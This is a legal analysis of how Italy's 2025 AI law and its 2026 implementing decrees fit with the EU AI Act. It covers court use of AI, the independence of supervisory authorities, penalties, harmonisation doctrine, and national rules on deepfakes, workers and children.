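The bill's list of permitted uses did not align well with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Suppose a judge finishes a draft judgment and runs a tool that flags dates contradicting the case file. The tool is probably not high-risk under the Act, because it improves completed human work, but the bill would arguably have prohibited it, because it does not organise the court's work or search case law. The bill allowed legal research, which can be high-risk under the Act, though courts may use high-risk systems that meet the Act's requirements.

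Article 15(1) of the law drops the list and reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. This fits the AI Act, under whose preamble AI may support judges but not replace them.

However, Article 15(3) of the law adds a restriction that was not in the bill. Until the AI Act is fully implemented, the Ministry of Justice must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. Low-risk systems are not exempt, so the judge in the example still needs the ministry's approval. The transition will last longer than senators could have expected in March 2025, because the EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed postponing those for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, according to Burelli.

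The justice committee asked unsuccessfully for a return to the bill's narrower wording, citing hearings where the need for clear limits on AI in courts had emerged. In November 2024 it had also suggested that the ministry certify and monitor AI in courts. The authorisation in Art. 15(3) resembles that idea.

### The independence of the authorities

The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that check high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates breaches. Article 20 of the Italian law makes the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority. Article 18 of the bill had already named these two agencies.

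The Commission reminded Italy that a stricter standard applies to the supervision of high-risk AI systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes. AI Act Art. 74(8) requires the supervisor of these systems to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on police use of personal data. The supervisor's members may not take instructions from anyone, and the state may dismiss them only on narrow grounds such as serious misconduct.

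ACN does not fit this description. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss its director general, and under Art. 28 of the law the agency needs the prime minister's authorisation to join consortia, foundations or companies. Both agencies must also promote AI, which is in tension with their role in supervising it.

The case for independence is strongest where the government itself uses the AI. If the police misuse facial recognition, the agency that has to investigate them answers to the head of the same government. But ACN already has technical staff, while a new authority would have to recruit them. Money was also short. In July 2024 the government told the Senate's budget committee that both agencies would manage with existing resources, and that AgID had already allocated all its reserves.

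Italy did not need a new authority for the sensitive areas, because its data protection authority, the Garante, qualifies automatically. But Art. 20(2) of the law makes ACN the market surveillance authority without excluding the police, borders or courts. Although Art. 20(4) preserves the Garante's existing powers, this is probably not enough, because it does not give the Garante a new role.

Parliament added the Bank of Italy, CONSOB (financial markets) and IVASS (insurance) as AI supervisors in their own sectors under AI Act Art. 74(6). Their leaders join the authorities' coordination committee when it discusses those sectors. The EU policy committee had asked for this in November 2024, and the Commission's recorded points do not mention it. A bank's credit-scoring system therefore has an AI Act supervisor outside the government's control, but a police facial recognition system does not.

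### Penalties and unlawful uses

Article 22(3) of the bill authorised the government to issue decrees regulating the use of AI for unlawful purposes. The Commission pointed out that Article 99 of the AI Act already deals with penalties for breaches of the Act. Fines under that article for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission was presumably worried that Italy would create a second set of penalties for the same conduct.

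Article 24(2)(d) of the Italian law now ties the fines that authorities can impose to the limits and procedures of Article 99 of the AI Act. A further clause lets the government depart from the usual Italian ceiling of €150,000 for fines set by government decree, which is far too low for Article 99.

Article 24(3) of the law keeps the separate mandate on unlawful uses but narrows its instructions. Under the bill, the government could have made it a crime to omit security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI. The law allows this only where the omission creates a concrete danger to life, safety or national security. It also drops the bill's open-ended mandate to create other AI offences.

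The two sets of penalties could still overlap in some cases. Suppose a company sells hospitals triage software without protecting it against tampering, and an attacker changes the order in which patients see a doctor. Once the high-risk duties apply, ACN could fine the company under the AI Act, and a prosecutor could charge its managers over the same omission. This may be lawful, since criminal law is largely a national matter and Art. 99 does not exclude criminal penalties. Whether the penalties conflict depends on how the government drafts the offence.

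### Who caused which change

Parliament amended these articles after the Commission's opinion, but not always because of it. Three earlier documents had already addressed the bill's content. In June 2024, AssoSoftware's *Nota di commento al DdL Governo I.A. 27 giugno 2024* warned that the bill's general principles departed from the AI Act's risk categories. Burelli's *Prime brevi considerazioni sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* identified possible conflicts with EU law. On 2 July 2024, the constitutional affairs committee gave advice on the definition of AI models.

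The Commission and the two committees share the credit for the new definitions. The constitutional affairs committee asked only for coordination with the AI Act, which the Senate could have achieved by copying the Act's text. The Commission's opinion is the first document in the Senate file to raise the idea of referring to the Act instead of copying it. The EU policy committee suggested a direct reference about two weeks later.

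The Commission's influence is clearest on patients' right to information. The Senate deleted exactly the two items the Commission had objected to, and no committee opinion in the file recommends narrowing that right. The Commission probably also prompted the softer wording on professionals and courts, since the justice committee was pressing for stricter rules on both. Italy seems to have added the financial regulators on its own initiative.

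Burelli attributes the new reference in Art. 1 to a parliamentary amendment, which does not establish who inspired it. One clue is that on 18 March 2025 the budget committee cleared amendments 1.100, 2.100, 7.100, 12.100, 14.100, 18.100 and 22.100, one for each article behind the Commission's seven points. The justice committee attributes three of them to the rapporteurs, and the common numbering suggests that the rapporteurs wrote the others too. The same series covers bill Arts. 16, 17 and 25, on which the Commission is not known to have commented, so the rapporteurs were not only responding to the Commission.

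## What Member States may still legislate alongside the AI Act

The AI Act has no general clause marking off what it leaves to national law. Someone drafting a national AI rule has to work this out from the Act's scope, a handful of permissions spread across its articles, and Court of Justice case law that is older than the internet. Five questions, taken in order, cover most cases:

1. Does the AI Act already regulate the matter? Compare who is bound, which systems are covered and what conduct is at issue, since two rules on "deepfakes" may have nothing else in common. If the Act is silent, go to question 5.
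2. Does the national rule repeat the Act? Then delete it, or replace it with a reference.
3. Does it add a duty, a limit or a stricter condition? Then it needs a permission.
4. Does the Act expressly give that permission? Then the rule can stand, within the terms of the permission.
5. Does the rule pursue another aim, such as punishing harm to a person or governing a profession? Then it may survive without a permission, provided it does not obstruct the Act and restricts trade no more than its aim requires.

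Lawyers largely agree on the first four. They disagree on the fifth, because they disagree on how much of the field the Act occupies.

### Copying a regulation and completing it

The ban on copying comes from *Variola* (case 34/73, 1973), a dispute before a Trieste court over Italian charges on imported cereals. The Italian judge asked whether a state could reproduce a regulation in its own legislation, and the Court said no, because a state may not conceal from people that a rule comes from EU law. People who think a rule is Italian will interpret it by Italian methods, and may think a later Italian statute can repeal it.

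*Amsterdam Bulb* (case 50/76, 1977) concerned Dutch rules on flower bulb exports that partly reproduced EU regulations. The Court repeated the ban on concealment, but held that where a regulation provides no penalties, a state may choose its own, including criminal ones. A state may therefore fill gaps that a regulation leaves open.

The ban has a small exception. In a 1985 case against Italy (272/83), the Court accepted that regional laws could repeat parts of a regulation to make the whole set of rules coherent and comprehensible. A national AI law that quotes one definition and names its source is probably safe, though Burelli has doubts about even a bare reference to the Act's definitions.

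### Where the AI Act leaves room

Recital 1 of the AI Act rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. The main provisions that leave room for national law, or require it, are these:

| AI Act | What a state may or must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 2(3) | May regulate AI used exclusively for defence, the military or national security | The exclusion does not cover ordinary policing |
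| Art. 2(11) | May protect workers better when employers use AI | Only rules more favourable to workers |
| Art. 5(5) | May let police use live biometric identification in public places, or restrict it more than the Act does | Must notify the rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them |
| Art. 26(10) | May restrict biometric identification from recorded material more than the Act does | Other EU law still applies |
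| Art. 50(6) | May keep other transparency duties for deployers | Scope uncertain |
| Art. 70 | Must name supervisory authorities | They must act independently and impartially |
| Art. 99(1) | Must set penalties for breaches of the Act | The Act sets the ceilings for fines |

The uncertainty over Art. 50(6) affects many national rules. In *I confini del diritto dell'Unione nella regolazione dell'IA*, Baldini reads the provision as covering only deployers of the systems that Art. 50 itself regulates, such as deepfake tools and emotion recognition. On this reading, a state could not rely on Art. 50(6) to require lawyers to tell clients that they use a spelling checker. The text is less clear, because it refers to deployers of "AI systems" without qualification. However, it provides only that Art. 50 does not displace other duties. A drafter would still have to show that the rest of the Act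 does not displace them either.

If the AI Act does not permit a state to adopt a stricter new rule, the state can still ask the Commission to approve one under Art. 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Few AI rules would qualify, because the rule must protect the environment or the working environment, be based on new scientific evidence and address a problem specific to that state.

### How far the AI Act harmonises

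Hogan Lovells treats the Act as full harmonisation, which means states may neither tighten nor loosen its rules. Recital 1 supports this reading, as does the Act's main legal basis, Art. 114 TFEU, which exists to remove obstacles to the internal market. Baldini adds that the Commission's impact assessment aimed to prevent unilateral national action that would fragment that market. The best reply is that a recital cannot create a prohibition missing from the articles, which call the rules "harmonised" but do not forbid states to add to them.

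Burelli quotes another scholar, Inglese, who says that the EU legislature tried to move beyond the rigid choice between minimum and maximum harmonisation. Burelli agrees that the Act leaves states room in several places, and concludes that its harmonisation is neither quite minimum nor strictly maximum. This describes the text fairly well, but the Act's permissions can also be read as evidence against it. If states were generally free to go further, Art. 2(11) would hardly need to say that they may protect workers better. The description is also too loose for a ministry to determine whether a particular clause is lawful. Burelli's own criticism of the labelling rules as gold-plating assumes that harmonisation is maximum.

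Baldini instead argues that the Act fully harmonises the rules on placing AI systems on the market and putting them into service, whatever the system's risk. It also fully harmonises the transparency duties in Art. 50, except where Art. 50(6) leaves room for national rules. Member States may still make other rules on how people use AI, but these must pass the free movement test in *Italian Trailers* (2009). In that case, Italy had banned motorcycles from towing trailers. The Court held that a ban on using a product can restrict trade as much as a ban on selling it, because few people will buy a product they are not allowed to use. It nevertheless upheld Italy's ban on road safety grounds.

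The strongest objection to Baldini comes from Art. 1(2) of the Act. Baldini infers full harmonisation of transparency from the phrase "harmonised transparency rules" in point (d), but point (a) refers to harmonised rules for the "use" of AI systems in much the same terms. The Act also regulates use in detail outside Art. 50. It bans some uses, and Art. 26 sets out how deployers of high-risk systems must supervise them and how long they must keep logs. Burelli would also object, because on that view the Act applies to every use in every sector it does not expressly exclude, even where it imposes no duty. Baldini concedes that the Court may treat use as fully harmonised.

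Baldini's account is the most workable of the three once Art. 5 and Art. 26 are added to the harmonised part, because it gives different answers for different rules. Member States may then still legislate mainly on the use of systems on which the Act places almost no duties. Baldini argues that some of these systems are far from harmless, and gives the example of software that sets online prices in real time and can charge more to people in need. A state could not require such software to pass a national test before sale, but it could try to limit how shops set prices, subject to EU consumer law. Its case would be stronger if the limit applied to all personalised pricing, with or without AI.

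Applying the same approach to Art. 13 of the Italian law, Baldini finds the limit on professionals' use of AI compatible with the AI Act itself but still subject to the free movement test. The duty to inform clients must also pass that test, and Baldini doubts that Italy could show a need pressing enough to justify it.

### Three Italian rules under the test

Italy's parliament kept three rules that do not appear among the Commission's recorded objections. This does not mean the Commission approved them, since it can still object to provisions it did not challenge in 2024.

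#### The deepfake offence

Article 26 of Italy's AI law added Article 612-quater to the criminal code. The new article makes it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, images, videos or voices that have been falsified with AI and are likely to deceive people about their authenticity. The penalty is one to five years in prison, and prosecution usually requires a complaint from the victim.

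The AI Act addresses a different aspect of deepfakes. Art. 50(4) requires deployers to disclose them, and the Act does not count a person using AI for private purposes as a deployer. If a man posts a fake recording of his former partner confessing to theft, the Act probably does not require him to disclose that it is fake, but he can be guilty of the Italian offence. The offence does not apply to the company that built the voice tool, so it does not affect what anyone may sell.

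The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act ban certain AI systems and uses that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It increases the overlap, but the EU legislature anticipated this. Recitals 15 and 16 of the amending regulation, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), leave room for national criminal prosecution and for national remedies protecting a person's image, privacy and dignity. The only condition is that states do not try or punish someone twice for the same offence. Even this may seldom be a problem, because making an image and spreading it are different acts, so the offence passes at question 5.

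#### The duty to inform workers

Article 11 of the Italian law requires employers to tell workers about the use of AI in the cases set out in Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997. That article covers fully automated systems that monitor workers or that take or inform decisions on matters such as hiring, tasks, performance and dismissal.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty only partly overlaps with the Italian duty under the 1997 decree. A warehouse program that assigns shifts by fixed rules, without AI, can fall under the decree but not the Act. A system that ranks staff for promotion but leaves the decision to a manager can be high-risk under the Act, yet may fall outside the Italian duty because it is not fully automated.

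The Italian duty satisfies question 4 because Art. 2(11) of the AI Act allows rules that are more favourable to workers. It cannot replace the EU duty, so an employer covered by both must comply with both. For now, the Italian duty has more practical effect because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in employment until December 2027.

#### Parental consent for under-14s

Art. 4(4) of the law, as printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), requires a parent's consent for children under 14 both to access AI technologies and to have their personal data processed as a result. The data requirement is unremarkable, since Italy had already set 14 as the age at which children can give their own consent when an online service relies on it. The GDPR lets states set that age between 13 and 16.

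The rule on children's access to AI is the weakest of the three. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability, but it sets no minimum age for using AI. The Italian rule covers all AI, whatever the risk. Read literally, it requires a twelve-year-old to get permission to play an AI-enabled video game, which the Commission gives as an example of minimal risk. Under full harmonisation, the rule is an unauthorised restriction on use. Under Baldini's approach, Italy can cite child protection, which is a good reason, but it would struggle to show that such a broad rule is necessary.

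Italy's best defence is to treat the provision as a family law rule that settles who decides for a child and places no duty on companies. The absence of any specific penalty supports this interpretation. If an authority instead used the provision to demand age checks from chatbot providers, the provision would look like a rule on online services that needs notifying. It would also conflict with *Google Ireland* (2023), in which the Court held that a state may not impose general duties on online platforms established in another member state.

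### A French rule on public algorithms

Baldini applies the same reasoning to a French law of 2016, the *Loi pour une République numérique*. When a French authority uses an algorithm to make an individual decision, it must tell the person concerned, who can ask for the main rules behind the calculation. Baldini thinks the law may conflict with the AI Act, because it adds transparency duties beyond the limited ones Art. 50(6) allows.

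The French rule seems easier to defend than the Italian duty on professionals. It binds only public authorities, concerns how they justify their own decisions, and applies to simple algorithms as well as AI. It does not stop anyone from selling them software. For a state that wants more openness about AI in government, the French rule is a safer model than a duty covering every private user of AI.

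### What law Art. 3(5) can cure

Under Art. 3(5), the Italian law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the whole law as a set of complementary provisions with no new obligations.

The clause is useful where a provision is ambiguous. A chatbot company accused of failing to check ages can cite it to argue that Art. 4(4) does not require age checks. Together with the interpretation clause in Art. 1(2), it gives a court good reason to choose the milder reading.

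The clause can have little effect on a provision that is clear. Art. 13(2) obliges professionals to inform clients about the AI they use, and a court would have to either apply that specific duty despite the clause or treat the duty as meaningless. The clause also does not obviously apply to measures that are not obligations, such as the preference for data centres in Italy. It does not resolve the objection under *Variola* either, since a copied rule is unlawful even though it adds no obligation.

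The Court of Justice is unlikely to accept that the clause fixes every conflict with EU law. In a 1974 case about nationality quotas on French merchant ships (Case 167/73), France argued that it did not apply the quotas to nationals of other member states. The Court still found a breach, because leaving the text in force kept people uncertain about their rights. A state that knows a provision conflicts with EU law has to change it.

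### Whether Italy needed the law

Burelli concluded in February 2025 that the articles examined would be superfluous even if they did not conflict with EU law, and that the motive for the bill seemed mainly political. According to Business24, the government had presented the bill as a way to balance the opportunities of AI against the risks of misuse, underuse and harmful use. In a June 2026 communiqué, reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), the government called Italy's framework the first comprehensive national one in Europe and fully consistent with the AI Act.

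Burelli is right that the general principles and definitions add little to the AI Act, but that criticism does not apply to the whole law. Italy had to name authorities and set penalties, and police cannot use live facial recognition in public unless national law allows it. A much shorter law could have done all this. The deepfake offence is useful too, though parliament could have put it in an ordinary criminal bill.

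### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed for the states

The amending regulation of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not settle the argument over harmonisation. Under Recital 4, the Commission and national authorities should ensure that the enforcement of "sectoral and national laws" does not create overlaps or divergent interpretations. This wording implies that some national laws will remain alongside the Act but does not specify which.

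Several of its changes do affect what states can usefully enact:

- The Commission's AI Office gains more exclusive supervision. With some exceptions, it covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both, so a national authority has less to supervise.
- States may allow real-world testing of AI in certain regulated products, for which they need a national framework. They must notify it to the Commission before using it.
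- Companies now have to support their staff's AI literacy, where the original text required them to ensure it. A national law that restored the stricter duty for all companies would undo a deliberate relaxation.

The regulation also postpones the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it postpones them to 2 August 2028, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. It would be risky for a Member State to impose these duties earlier, because that would take away the time the EU meant to give companies. Rules that favour workers are safer, since Art. 2(11) does not depend on those dates.

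### The implementing decrees of 2026

The Italian government has used the mandate in Article 24 of Italy's AI law to draft two legislative decrees, which have the force of statute. One covers police use of AI and civil and criminal liability, and the other covers the authorities' powers and training. The cabinet gave the two decrees preliminary approval on 10 June 2026 and final approval on 4 August, according to ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026). Neither had appeared in the official gazette by 5 August, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026). The mandate ran for twelve months from 10 October 2025, so anyone relying on the decrees should check their date of adoption as well as their final wording.

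The employment rule has a solid legal basis. An employer may not leave the decision to hire, discipline or dismiss someone entirely to an automated system, and a dismissal that breaks this rule is void. Art. 2(11) of the AI Act permits such a rule for existing workers. That provision fits job applicants less well, but the final version of the rule does not cover the search for and selection of candidates, even when software rejects someone before the next round.

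The police rules rely on Art. 5(5) of the AI Act. The Act requires prior authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority for each use of live facial recognition. According to noze, the decree gives this task to the public prosecutor when police want to prevent a crime, and to a judge during investigations. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which supports giving them this role. However, the Court of Justice held in *Prokuratuur* (2021) that an Estonian prosecutor who directed investigations was not independent enough to authorise access to phone data. That judgment does not decide the matter, because the AI Act is worded differently, but a defendant would cite it.

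The other decree, on the authorities' powers and training, partly addresses the Commission's concern about independence. It sets out the data protection authority's powers over AI used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The AI Act requires the same independence from authorities that supervise AI used in the courts and democratic processes. Noze includes these two areas in the data protection authority's role, but the government's communiqué doesn't.

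The decree on police use and liability also creates a criminal offence, Art. 437-bis, of failing to adopt safety measures for high-risk systems. noze reports that the penalty in the June draft was one to five years in prison if the failure endangered someone's life or safety, and two to eight if it endangered public safety or state security. *Amsterdam Bulb* and Art. 99(1) support criminal penalties for breaching duties that the AI Act imposes, but not new technical duties for AI companies. The government has adjusted the decree on the authorities to the EU's new dates, but noze expects the offence to apply as soon as the decree creating it enters into force. Italy might then punish companies for omitting measures that EU law does not require until December 2027.

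Whether Italy had to notify the decrees under the TRIS procedure depends on similar distinctions. The Directive exempts rules that merely carry out binding EU law, which should cover the penalties for breaching the Act. An offence based on Italian technical requirements would be harder to exempt. The government said in June that the decrees came from "constant dialogue" with the EU (Briotti, 2026, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*), but dialogue does not replace notification. Neither the August communiqué nor noze mentions a notification of the decrees or an infringement procedure against Law 132/2025. The Commission's public databases list both kinds of file, and a company facing a penalty under the decrees should search them, because a court must disregard a technical rule that Italy should have notified but didn't.
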